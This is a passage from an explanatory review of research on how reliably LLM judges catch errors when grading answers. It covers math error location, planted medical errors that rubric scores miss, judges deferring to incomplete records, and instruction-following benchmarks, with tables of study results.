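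Longer reasoning sometimes made this worse. On a set of altered grade-school problems, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B fell from 96% with a one-word verdict to 86% when it could reason first. Laddha and colleagues report that its errors were concentrated on solutions with partly correct reasoning and a wrong final answer. The judge followed the plausible steps and accepted the wrong answer, although its prompt contained the correct one. On two sets of solutions to harder competition problems, graded by people, *Rethinking LLM Judges* (2026) found that free-form reasoning often made judges' grades less consistent and did not significantly improve their accuracy, while prescribing a structure for the reasoning often improved agreement.

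### Finding the wrong step

An error in the lease answer would test different abilities depending on the judge's task. Suppose the answer correctly sets up $10,500 × 9/12 but writes the result as $8,775 instead of $7,875. A judge with the reference answer can compare the two figures and reject the solution without understanding leases. To locate the error, the judge has to follow the working to the first wrong line. If a later line gives the expense as $7,875, the judge can spot the contradiction without a reference, but only if it compares the two lines.

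The models that Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) tested in *LLMs cannot spot math errors* were much worse at locating errors than at solving the problems. The test used 1,002 wrong solutions to grade-school problems and 2,077 to competition problems. Each model had to name the first wrong step, and was sometimes also given a correct solution. The table gives the share of solutions for which each model named exactly the right step.

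| Model | Grade school, no reference | Grade school, with reference | Competition, no reference | Competition, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54% | 64% | 39% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 50% | 62% | 24% | 40% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 55% | 64% | 43% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Math | 45% | 30% | 22% | 29% |
| Random guess | 18% | 18% | 10% | 10% |

Llama 3.1 405B solves about 97% of problems from the same grade-school benchmark, yet it found the first error in only half of the wrong solutions. Seeing a correct solution helped, but the model still misplaced more than a third of the errors. Part of the difficulty was matching the student's steps to those in the reference solution. A student might take six steps and introduce an unknown x, while the reference takes three steps and uses no unknown. When the models first rewrote the student's solution with as few corrections as possible,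 GPT-4o's score on the competition problems rose from 44% to 49%, and Llama 3.1 405B's rose from 40% to 48%.

A model's ability to solve a problem had little to do with its ability to find the error. The researchers trained a classifier to predict which errors a model would locate, and solving the problem accounted for only 1.1% of the classifier's measured feature importance. The best predictor was how closely the reference matched the student's work. Most of these models solve nearly all grade-school problems, so differences in solving ability could not explain much there. But the link was also weak on the competition problems, where the models differed more.

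The prompt told the models that an error existed and asked where it was, so these figures do not show that GPT-4o would accept 46% of the wrong grade-school solutions. A judge can be sure that a result is wrong and still blame the wrong line, particularly when a misreading of the question only shows up several steps later. The models tended to place such misreadings too late. A judge that gives partial credit, however, will give the wrong score if it misplaces the error.

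Qwen 2.5 72B Math, a specialist math model, was good at solving the problems, but its score on the grade-school solutions fell from 45% to 30% when it had a reference and to 19% when it wrote its own correction. In an example that Srivatsa and colleagues examined, it left the student's mistake in place and then gave x several contradictory values to make the solution end at the reference's answer, although it could solve the same step correctly on its own. Checking only the final answer would have passed this faulty correction.

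### Students' errors and planted errors

More recent models still have trouble with partial credit. *RealMath-Eval* tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen 3.5 Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 as judges, with a reference solution and a step-by-step rubric. The judges graded 224 answers from high-school exams, on topics such as trigonometry and derivatives, and 224 solutions that language models had written in the role of students. The table shows how often each judge's score differed from the expert's by at least two points.

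| Judge | Solutions written by models | Students' exam answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13% | 29% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 17% | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43% | 49% |

The rubric was clear enough for human graders to apply. A second grader scored 50 of the exam answers, matched the first exactly on 82% of them, and never differed by two points. The models can also solve high-school math problems almost perfectly. Of the 64 exam answers that Gemini 3 Pro misgraded by two points or more, the largest group, 26, involved judging how severe an error was. In these, the model often gave partial credit after a calculation error for reasoning that the student had not shown. Another 20 involved gaps in the logic, which it tended not to penalize.

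The judges may lack the ability to follow unfamiliar reasoning, which is different from the ability to solve the problem. The students' steps were harder for a smaller language model to predict, with an average likelihood score for the next step of 0.11, compared with 0.33 for solutions written by models. Changing the writing style did not close the grading gap, which suggests that the reasoning itself was unfamiliar. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers matched the two sets by problem and size but not by the errors they contained.

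Judges seem to handle machine-written reasoning better than human reasoning, so planted-error tests like the FBI study, in which a language model writes the errors, may understate how often judges miss errors in human work. The direction of the bias is less clear for answers from models. GPT-4-Turbo planted the FBI study's errors on request in otherwise sound answers, whereas a model that makes a mistake while trying to be right may build the rest of its solution around it. That could make the solution more coherent and the mistake harder to catch. But a wrong total at the bottom of a correct column is much the same error whether or not someone planted it.

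### Totals that contradict the items

Limited ability is a poor explanation for a judge missing the false total in the Madrid reply, because the judge only has to add four numbers to catch it.

Some results are the opposite of what the ability view predicts. In the FBI study, GPT-4-Turbo did worse on final answers that contradicted the working than on miscalculations, which take more skill to catch. The model had the skill to find these contradictions, so perhaps it checks the last line less closely when the working is correct.

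Budgets and financial reports let an experimenter test separately whether a judge can do the arithmetic and whether it checks it. The experimenter could change only the total in a budget, have a judge score the whole document, and then give the same judge just the column of figures and ask for the sum. If the judge scored the budget highly and got the sum wrong, inability would be a reasonable explanation. If it scored the budget highly but added the column correctly, it must have skipped the addition or ignored the result when scoring.

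The tutoring company's pitch deck happened to come close to this test. Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.1 found its mismatched revenue figures only after Song and colleagues changed the grading procedure. Both models could already do the arithmetic, but the original prompt hadn't told them to check it.

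## Factual errors and the view that judges check only what they are told to check

A judge with a rubric awards points for what the rubric lists. If no criterion covers the Prado's opening year, the Madrid reply loses no points for getting it wrong, even if the judge could supply the correct year. On this view, judges miss errors because of their instructions. Scores should stay the same when an error falls outside the rubric and drop once a criterion covers it.

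The most detailed evidence comes from medicine, where developers often grade models with rubrics. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each of the 5,000 health conversations in OpenAI's HealthBench. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted clinical errors in answers to such health questions and checked whether the scores changed.

### Generic and specific rubrics

They first tested how much the content of a rubric matters, using 490 pairs of answers from a public dataset called MedHallu. Each pair has a correct answer to a medical question and a convincing wrong one. Three judges scored every answer separately under three kinds of rubric. The generic rubric applied the same 12 criteria to every question, including three on factual accuracy. The second kind, generated by a tool called OpenRubrics, had about 8 general criteria per question. The third, generated by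 another tool, RubricHub, had about 29 per question, most of which named specific facts. For a question about the cause of type 1 diabetes, a generic criterion might require the answer to be correct, while a specific one might require it to name an autoimmune attack on insulin-producing cells.

The researchers measured the results with a version of AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a common measure of how well scores separate two groups. For pairs, it is the share in which the judge scores the correct answer higher, with each tie counting as half. If the judge scores the correct answer higher in three of ten pairs and gives equal scores in six, the AUROC is (3 + 3)/10, or 0.6. A judge that guesses gets an AUROC of about 0.5, and so does one that always gives both answers the same score.

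The table shows the AUROC of the weakest and strongest judges on the easiest and hardest pairs.

| Rubric | Qwen3-14B, easy | Qwen3-14B, hard | GPT-4.1, easy | GPT-4.1, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| OpenRubrics | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| RubricHub | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.79 |

With the specific rubrics, the small Qwen3-14B did nearly as well as GPT-4.1. On hard pairs, it had scored the wrong answer higher more often than the correct one, and the specific rubrics reversed this. Only the rubric changed, so the gain fits the view that judges check only what they are told to check. But a specific rubric also supplies facts the judge may lack, which could explain the gain equally well. On easy pairs, GPT-4.1 did slightly better with the generic rubric, presumably because it already had the facts and needed only a general instruction to check them.

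The researchers then removed every fact-checking criterion from the RubricHub rubrics for the hard pairs. GPT-4.1's AUROC fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. However, those criteria made up 79% of the rubrics, and removing that much of any rubric would probably produce more ties. A fairer test would have compared this with removing the same number of criteria at random. The results for individual criteria are stronger evidence. Among criteria that at least one of the two answers met, fact-checking ones were about twice as likely as the others to separate the correct answer from the wrong one.

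RubricHub's rubrics were also generated with access to most of the research abstract behind the correct answer. On the hard pairs, a small model that only checked whether this text supported each answer did nearly as well as the judges did with the rubrics. The rubrics were close to a reference answer broken into pieces, and few rubric writers have a reference answer to work from.

### Planting errors in medical answers

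For the main experiment, OpenAI's o3 answered questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional (clinicians' tasks) and LiveMedBench (clinical cases posted online). Farrow and colleagues drew a list of 13 kinds of error from published research and revised it with clinicians' advice. Two models had to agree on which kinds could fit each answer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then planted one error in a copy of the answer. A program limited the size of the edit, which for a wrong dose could add or remove at most six tokens (words or parts of words). Another model then checked that the error was of the intended kind and could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and that the text still read smoothly.

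The same model had to reject edits that left the answer contradicting itself. If an answer gave the length of a drug course in two places, for example, the edit had to change both. The experiment therefore covers errors like the wrong year for the Prado, but not errors like the false total in the Madrid table.

Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and a pharmacist, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80% of the reviews, they judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. One edit changed the painkillers suggested for a child with an ear infection from acetaminophen or ibuprofen to aspirin. Both reviewers said this could change the child's care, since aspirin can give children Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness.

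### Errors that cost nothing

The planted errors left the score unchanged in 58% of cases on HealthBench, 77% on LiveMedBench and 89% on HealthBench Professional. Rubrics on HealthBench Professional average about two criteria per question, compared with eleven on HealthBench. In another 4% to 11% of pairs, the flawed answer scored higher than the original. The AUROC was 0.60 on HealthBench, 0.54 on LiveMedBench and 0.52 on HealthBench Professional.

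The next table gives the HealthBench results for each kind of error. The second column shows how often reviewers thought the error could change a patient's care. The third shows how often the rubric had no specific criterion about the altered content.

| Planted error | Could change care | No relevant criterion | Original scored higher | Same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent case treated as minor | 100% | 24% | 73% | 24% |
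| Treatment that contradicts the evidence | 94% | 45% | 61% | 34% |
| Drug unsafe for this patient | 94% | 47% | 57% | 39% |
| Minor case treated as urgent | 72% | 47% | 47% | 42% |
| Missing step or safeguard | 94% | 35% | 34% | 56% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 41% | 31% | 56% |
| Conclusion applied too broadly | 67% | 64% | 20% | 70% |
| Wrong dose or schedule | 100% | 72% | 20% | 69% |
| Unwarranted certainty | 67% | 79% | 18% | 73% |
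| Unsupported extra diagnosis | 72% | 80% | 19% | 67% |
| Wrong threshold for acting | 100% | 88% | 16% | 72% |
| Invented study or statistic | 50% | 95% | 19% | 66% |
| Failure to ask for needed information (6 pairs) | 56% | 33% | 0% | 67% |

The reviewers agreed that every wrong dose and wrong threshold they saw could change a patient's care. Yet about 70% of these errors left the HealthBench score unchanged. The score also stayed the same for 85% of wrong doses and 80% of wrong thresholds on LiveMedBench, and for 93% and 91% on HealthBench Professional. This is strong evidence that judges check only what they are told to check. A physician writing a rubric can foresee that chest pain needs urgent attention, but cannot list every number that an answer might get wrong. A model trained on such scores would not be penalized for most wrong doses.

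But gaps in the rubric do not explain every miss. The rubrics had a relevant criterion for most of the wrong diagnoses and missing steps, but only about a third of those errors lowered the score. Even criteria about the drug in question seldom caught a wrong dose (AUROC 0.62 on their own), perhaps because many named the drug without giving the amount. Longer rubrics helped little. The AUROC was 0.60 for HealthBench questions with 16 to 31 criteria and 0.57 for those with 2 to 6, because the extra criteria favored the flawed answer nearly as often as the original.

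The choice of judge also mattered. Given the same rubrics and a similar set of 2,039 HealthBench pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the original higher in 40% of pairs and GPT-4.1 in 31%. For unsupported extra diagnoses, the AUROC was 0.78 with Gemini and 0.51 with GPT-4.1. Gemini's scores evidently reflected knowledge that was not in the rubrics.

*Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) used a model to look for faults in medical rubrics. The model flagged 65% of the criteria in HealthBench Professional as misaligned or too rigid, and 30% for combining several requirements. Splitting the combined criteria changed scores by up to 16 points on the affected conversations but did not change the ranking of the evaluated models.

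### When a record replaces checking

A cleaner test keeps the judge and the error the same and changes only what the judge is told. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, did this with citations to outdated internet standards. The Internet Engineering Task Force publishes these standards as numbered documents and sometimes replaces an older document with a newer one. The researchers chose 48 replacements and asked which document specified a topic on a given date. For each, they wrote one wrong answer that cited the replaced document.

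They also wrote three kinds of correct answer to expose judges that take shortcuts. The first cited the newer document. The second cited the old document on a date before its replacement existed, so a judge that objects to every old citation would wrongly flag it. The third cited an older document that a newer one had updated but not replaced, which a judge would wrongly flag if it objects whenever a newer document exists.

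Shah and colleagues gave each judge the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, with any sentence about the replacement removed. In some tests, they also included a line from a record of replacements. They counted an error as caught only if the judge's output stated that the cited document had been replaced. With a correct record, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors. The researchers then deleted half of the record's entries, so that it listed 24 replaced documents as "in force". The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught.

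| Judge | No record | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | Record labeled unverified | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Gemini could detect nearly all of these errors from the documents, but it caught only one when the record indicated otherwise. It had the same documents in both cases, so a lack of ability cannot explain the difference. Gemini raised no objection to most of the answers it missed, even when the record contained only a true statement that it listed no replacement. Detection dropped again when the researchers deleted a different, partly overlapping set of 24 entries.

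It was reasonable for the judges to rely on the record, since nothing in the prompt suggested that it had gaps. But the warning did not lead them to weigh the record against the documents. With no record, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of the 48 documents that a newer document had only updated. With the incomplete record it flagged none, and with the warning added it flagged 8 again. It seems to have switched from relying on the record to relying on its own reading. When the researchers let judges report a conflict between the record and the documents, Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 errors, while the others rarely or never did.

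The judges handled the dates well, raising at most 3 false alarms on 48 old citations that were correct at the time. But they may have relied on resemblance to identify replacements, since the two documents had nearly identical titles in 33 of the 48 cases. When the titles differed and there was no record, Claude caught 7 of 15 errors and Gemma only 2. A contract amendment can look very different from the contract it changes, so judges may do worse on legal documents.

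### Naming the error in advance

Judges can miss errors even when told what kind to look for, so a lack of instructions doesn't fully explain their failures. Farrow and colleagues turned each error description on their list into a criterion that deducted seven points from an answer, and GPT-4.1 then regraded the HealthBench answers. With the matching criterion, it flagged 91% of the invented studies and statistics, 86% of the minor cases treated as urgent and 62% of the wrong treatments, but only 31% of the wrong doses, 17% of the wrong thresholds and 2% of the missing steps. Judges in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* also had trouble with omissions.

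Under most of these criteria, the judge flagged fewer than 2% of the original answers. The exception was failing to ask for needed information, for which it flagged about 45%. The judge sometimes reported an error under the wrong criterion, so the rates for the matching criteria understate how often it noticed errors.

The high score for invented studies was misleading because GPT-4.1 apparently rejected most specific citations, whether real or not. When the researchers replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024, it labeled 29 of them fabricated, often because it treated their dates as being in the future. It also rejected 8 of 10 real studies from before 2024.

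The missed dose errors are stronger evidence against the view. GPT-4.1 was given a criterion about wrong doses and still missed 69% of them. It may not have known the right dose, or it may not have checked every figure in a long answer. A general instruction to check the facts would have the same limits.

Newer judges can also overlook requirements that the rubric spells out. In an example from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the rubric required all information to stay within 2019–2023, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly marked that requirement as met. GPT-5.4 accepted code that followed a rule in some places and broke it in others. These are selected examples, so they do not show how common the problem is.

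Judges sometimes disregard their instructions. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), judges told to grade answers against a supplied reference often ignored it when it conflicted with their existing beliefs. These failures almost disappeared when the reference matched those beliefs, so the judges were able to follow the procedure. In Shah and colleagues' study, by contrast, judges deferred to a faulty record. Perhaps judges defer more readily when they have no firm belief.

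### Looking up the facts

A judge that does not know the right dose could look it up. Farrow and colleagues tried this on 380 HealthBench pairs in which both answers had received the same rubric score. GPT-4.1 divided each answer into about 32 claims, searched Google for each one and decided whether the results supported it. The planted error appeared among the claims in 88.7% of cases, and the judge flagged 87.5% of those. Overall, it caught about 78% of the errors, including about 83% of the wrong doses and 61% of the wrong thresholds.

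The same procedure flagged the corresponding claim in 55% of the original answers. Nobody verified those claims, so some may have been real mistakes by o3, but a check that flags more than half of the originals is not ready to use as a score. GPT-4.1 could flag many of these errors when it had to examine each claim and had evidence to consult. The test introduced both conditions at once, so it does not show which one helped more.

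In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) changed only the evidence available to the judges. They asked small open models whether short factual answers were correct. A judge that was unsure received web search results and decided again, and if it was still unsure it gave no verdict. Under the same limit on the error rate, judges that could search gave verdicts on substantially more answers than judges that relied on memory alone. Both were told to decide whether each answer was correct, so missing instructions cannot explain the difference.

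*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) directly compared the effects of information and instructions. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The answer said the retrieved passages gave no cost, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge given only the answer missed the error in all three attempts, but flagged it when given the passages.

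In an experiment that varied what the judge saw, showing it the source material raised the share of errors it found by 32 percentage points. Stating the requirements did not help it find more errors, but it reduced false complaints by about 3.6 per error-free answer. This counts against the view that judges only need better instructions. However, the comparison favors the source material, because many of the errors contradicted it and a judge that had not seen it could only guess at them. Many of the paper's advance predictions failed, including the one for this experiment.

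### Writing criteria before seeing the answer

Models can easily write long lists of criteria, but someone still has to choose which ones to use. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) had a model write criteria for reviewing documents in business deals. On four new tasks, its full list covered 88% of the criteria in experts' rubrics. When the system had to choose 60 criteria without seeing those rubrics, coverage fell to 35%, although the right 60 would have covered the full 88%. A model decided which criteria matched, and no human checked its decisions. Even matching an expert's rubric would not be enough, since the HealthBench physicians' rubrics missed most of the wrong doses.

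Internal inconsistencies are easier to write criteria for in advance. Karkehabadi and colleagues describe a report that mentions seven retention awards worth $1.85 million, while the attached schedule lists six worth $1.775 million. A rubric writer can require totals to match their schedules without knowing about this discrepancy, and a similar criterion would cover the false total in the Madrid reply. A general criterion about dates would help less with the Prado date, because it would not give the judge the right year. The user's constraints should be the easiest to turn into criteria, because the request already states them.

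## Whether judges notice when an answer breaks the user's constraints

If judges check only what they are told to check, giving them a list of the user's constraints should fix the problem. The other two explanations predict that errors will remain even with the list. A judge that cannot tell whether an answer suits a given persona will still fail when the list includes that constraint. A judge that relies on appearances will mark a constraint as met whenever a fluent answer seems to meet it, and it should do worst on the best-written answers.

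Without such a list, GPT-4-Turbo missed more than half of the instruction-following errors in Doddapaneni and colleagues' study. Wen and colleagues designed IF-RewardBench, released in March 2026, to test judges both with and without one.

### How IF-RewardBench works

The benchmark has 842 instructions with about five constraints each. Some are single requests, while others come at the end of a conversation or follow a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that normally takes priority over the user's. One of 16 models wrote all eight answers to each instruction, which kept differences in writing style small. Two people judged each answer against each constraint, and an inspector settled their disagreements. The researchers used programs to check constraints where possible.

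Wen and colleagues recorded a preference between two answers only if one was at least as good on every constraint and better on at least one. In one of their examples, the user wants a meaningful sentence of at least eight words that uses no more than ten different letters, followed by a list of those letters. "The small cat sleeps on the warm mat" is long enough and comes with a list, but it uses 13 letters. "She sees bees at the tree" uses only seven, but it is too short and has no list. Each answer meets a constraint that the other breaks, so the benchmark records no preference. "I see three green trees in the street", with its list of eight letters, meets every constraint, so it ranks above both.

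Reviewers then removed ambiguous pairs, such as those where the losing answer was better written, leaving 9,145 pairs. The better answer was longer in 49% of them, so a judge could not succeed by favoring length.

In the test with the list of constraints, a judge assessed in a single pass whether the answer met each one, using a prompt from an earlier project called IF-CRITIC. The answer's score was the share of constraints the judge marked as met. In the test without the list, LLM judges compared the answers two at a time, and the researchers combined the results into a ranking. They tested reward models only without the list.

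### Rankings with and without the list

The table shows results for some of the 22 judges. The last two columns give the Kendall correlation between each judge's ranking and the human preferences.

| Judge | F1, followed constraints | F1, violated constraints | Ranking with list | Ranking without list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 | Not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 | Not tested |
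| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 | Not tested |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.897 | 0.628 | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.853 | 0.336 | 0.285 | 0.129 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.845 | 0.335 | 0.238 | 0.054 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 0.133 |

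If ties are ignored, Gemini 3 Pro's score of 0.609 means it ordered about 80% of pairs correctly, compared with 88% for people. All the reward models scored below 0.2, and the best of them, Skywork-Reward-V2, ordered only about 57% of pairs correctly. It scored 88% on LLMBar, an older test of instruction-following, so a developer relying on that test would have had little warning of this weakness.

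Every judge tested with and without the list ranked answers better with it on average. But the strongest judges gained little or nothing on single requests, where Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.561 with the list and 0.589 without it, and GPT-5 mini scored about 0.52 both ways. Gemini's gain came mostly from conversations, where the list raised its correlation from 0.460 to 0.599. A strong judge can apparently find the constraints in a single request without the list, but has more trouble working out which ones still apply after several turns.

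Judges can favor the wrong answer when the system prompt and the user's request conflict. In one example, the system prompt calls for three bullet points marked with asterisks, and the user asks for five marked with dashes. The system prompt should take priority, but Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and GLM-4.6 all preferred the answer that followed the user. On instructions from a set with many such conflicts, GLM-4.6's correlation without the list was −0.568, far worse than guessing. The list for the bullet-point example contains only the system prompt's constraints, so a judge that uses it doesn't have to decide which instructions take priority. These failures fit the view that judges need to be told what to check.

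However, the two tests also differ in how the judge evaluates answers. Without the list, it compares answers two at a time, making many comparisons for each instruction, while with the list it scores one answer at a time and can give several the same score. This may explain why the list did not help strong judges pick the best of eight answers to 300 new requests. The answers GPT-5 mini chose met 83.8% of constraints when it used the list and 85.7% when it compared answers directly. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 82.0% and 83.5%.

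### Why the score on violated constraints matters

The F1 scores on followed constraints look reassuring, but a judge could get almost the same result without reading the answers. Answers in IF-RewardBench follow 74.6% of their constraints, so a judge that marked every constraint as followed would have a precision of 0.746 and a recall of 1. Its F1 would be

$$\frac{2 \times 0.746 \times 1}{0.746 + 1} = 0.85$$

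Qwen 3 32B scored 0.853 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.845. Both judges were clearly close to approving everything, although the comparison with a judge that does so is approximate because Wen and colleagues averaged the scores over instructions. Such a judge would score 0 on violated constraints.

Missed violations also do more damage than the judge's accuracy suggests. Suppose an answer meets four constraints and breaks a fifth, and the judge marks all five as met. The judge is right on 80% of its verdicts, but it gives the answer a score of 1 instead of 0.8. An answer that meets all five constraints would get the same score, so training on these scores would not push the policy toward the better answer.

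Even people scored only 0.744 on violated constraints, which suggests that some violations are debatable. Gemini 3 Pro was not far behind on this measure but trailed people by more in ranking.

### Which constraints are hardest to judge

Judges did best on numerical constraints, such as writing a 15-line poem, and on format constraints, such as answering in JSON. They did worst on style and on what Wen and colleagues call situation, such as answering as Churchill near the end of the Second World War. People outperformed them by the widest margin on these two types. The list of constraints included these too, so missing instructions cannot explain the difference. The judges may lack the necessary social understanding, but a yes-or-no verdict may also be unsuitable for scoring a persona that is only partly convincing.

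Conditional constraints were harder for judges than simple ones. For example, an instruction might ask for a description of a painting in English if the painting contains an animal and in Chinese otherwise. The judge first has to decide whether there is an animal, so it can identify the answer's language correctly and still give the wrong verdict. Judges also ranked answers less accurately as the number of constraints rose, and in conversations of four or more turns.

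Answers from stronger models were harder to rank. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because the answers are better and more alike. If two answers differ on one constraint out of six, a single wrong verdict can erase the difference. The same difficulty would also be expected if judges reward plausible answers.

Judges still had to check carefully when they were given a list. With the same list, GLM-4.6's correlation fell from 0.422 to 0.284 when the researchers turned off its extended reasoning. Taking the majority verdict from five runs with reasoning raised the correlation to 0.484.

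Deliberate violations seem easier to catch. For *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of longer conversations, models wrote one answer meant to satisfy a constraint and another meant to break it. The researchers concluded that judges could reliably tell the two apart. The violations in IF-RewardBench are probably less obvious, because they came from models that were trying to comply.

### Constraints that an answer only partly meets

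A yes-or-no verdict cannot show that an answer meets part of a constraint. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the labels yes, partial and no. A small open model answered 141 instructions, and people labeled its answers on 653 constraints in total. One instruction asked for two sentences without the letter "e". The answer got a yes for length and grammar but a no for avoiding the letter, because it included "A fox hops near a lone tree".

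Of the 653 labels, 555 were yes, 33 partial and 65 no. The table compares some of the judges with a hypothetical one that always answers yes. The average F1 gives the three labels equal weight. The last column shows how often a judge's verdict on the same constraint varied across five runs.

| Judge | Accuracy | Average F1 | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers yes | 0.850 | 0.31 | 0% |
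| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 0.858 | 0.598 | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 0.828 | 0.637 | 5.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with reasoning | 0.848 | 0.603 | 14.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, without reasoning | 0.822 | 0.585 | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 0.809 | 0.616 | 14.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B, without reasoning | 0.853 | 0.529 | 24.2% |

Gemini's accuracy was barely higher than that of a judge that approves everything, and GPT-5.2's was lower. Their average F1 scores show that both could still tell good answers from bad ones. For most judges, F1 was high on "yes", lower on "no" and by far the lowest on "partial". They marked partly met constraints as "yes" more often than as "partial", despite instructions in the prompt not to reward fluency or overall quality when an answer broke a constraint. There were so few partial cases that small differences between judges mean little.

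GPT-5.2 was sometimes too strict as well as too lenient. It misjudged about 125 constraints, but only 98 were partly met or unmet, so it must have marked down at least 27 that the answers fully met.

A judge can also be consistent without being correct, as the always-yes judge shows. Without reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed fewer verdicts but was less accurate. Reordering the constraints or changing their layout altered between 3% and 11% of verdicts, depending on the judge. These changes corrected mistakes about as often as they introduced them. Rerunning a judge to see whether its verdict holds is therefore a poor test of whether the verdict is right.

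### Checking one criterion at a time

Newer judges do much better when they check a single, clear criterion. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* tested 18 models on 2,458 such checks of research reports and records of coding sessions. It measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met criteria that a judge accepts and the share of unmet criteria that it rejects. A judge that accepted everything would score 50%. On research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7%, while human annotators averaged 94.5%. On coding sessions, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4%, compared with the annotators' 90.5%.

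These results look far better than those from IF-RewardBench, but the task was easier in some ways. The researchers removed criteria that were subjective, ambiguous or made up of several conditions, and they asked for one verdict at a time. When they put four or five criteria for a coding session into one prompt, all six models they tried this with became less accurate, often by ten points or more. Combining criteria made little difference for research reports, which were much shorter.

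Most of the judges' remaining mistakes came from accepting partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion, or from adding requirements that the criterion did not contain. Three of the best judges shared at most about a fifth of their errors, so the criteria they got wrong were not simply too hard for all of them.

A judge sometimes has trouble finding the relevant part of an answer. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, had models write documents in which each constraint applied to one section, such as covering the origins of a tournament. People checked 305 passages, each against one constraint, and found that 78 failed. When Gemma 4 31B saw the full request and the whole document, it accepted 68 of the 78 failures. When it saw only the relevant passage and a short description of the section, it accepted 45. It wrongly rejected only 3 of the 227 good passages with the whole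 document and 6 with the passage alone.

Goldstein and colleagues conclude that judges given a whole document err mostly because they fail to find the relevant text, not because they misjudge it. Gemma accepted 68 failures when given the whole document and still accepted 45 of them when given only the relevant passage, so difficulty finding the text explains at most about a third of those acceptances. With only the passage, Qwen 2.5 32B accepted 29 failures instead of 74, but it also rejected 96 good passages instead of 22, so much of its apparent improvement came from being stricter overall.

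### Judges from late 2026

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 in October 2026. The judges graded reports on security weaknesses in fictional companies' cloud systems, using an inventory of each system for comparison. Some reports were correct, and others contained one planted flaw, such as a false or missing finding.

When the researchers asked only for an overall verdict, Sonnet passed every report that left out a finding, Haiku passed 83% and Opus 75%. Giving Sonnet the same inventory plus six yes-or-no checks written for each system made it catch every planted flaw, and it still passed 96% of the correct reports.

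The checks did not make the judges more thorough in general. In a further test, researchers added a real weakness to each inventory that whoever wrote the checks had not known about. Using the six checks, all three judges caught all 60 flaws that the checks covered but passed all 12 reports that omitted the new weakness. With a different rubric that included an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the inventory, Sonnet and Opus caught all 12 omissions and Haiku caught 11.

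This is strong evidence that judges, even recent models, check what they are told to check. But the checks have to match the task. When Opus wrote its own 12 checks for each system, Sonnet failed 96% of the correct reports, mostly because the checks required things that were not part of the task, such as advice on fixing the weaknesses. Checking was also relatively easy in this study, because the judge could compare each report directly with a complete inventory.

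### The Madrid budget as a checklist item

The request for a weekend in Madrid for under $600 gives a checklist of three constraints: length, location and cost. A judge that accepts the $580 total in the last row of the table marks all three as met and gives the reply a score of 1. The items in the table add up to $630, so the reply meets only two of the three and should score 0.67.

Suppose a second reply is identical except that it gives the correct total of $630. The same judge gives it 0.67, a third of a point less than the reply with the wrong total. Suppose a third reply replaces the $210 hotel with a $170 one, bringing the trip to $590. It deserves the full score, but the judge scores it no higher than the reply with the wrong total.

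Telling the judge to use only the text provided would not prevent this, because the $580 is in the text. Showing it only the relevant passage could make matters worse, because if that passage is the last row, the judge cannot discover the mistake.

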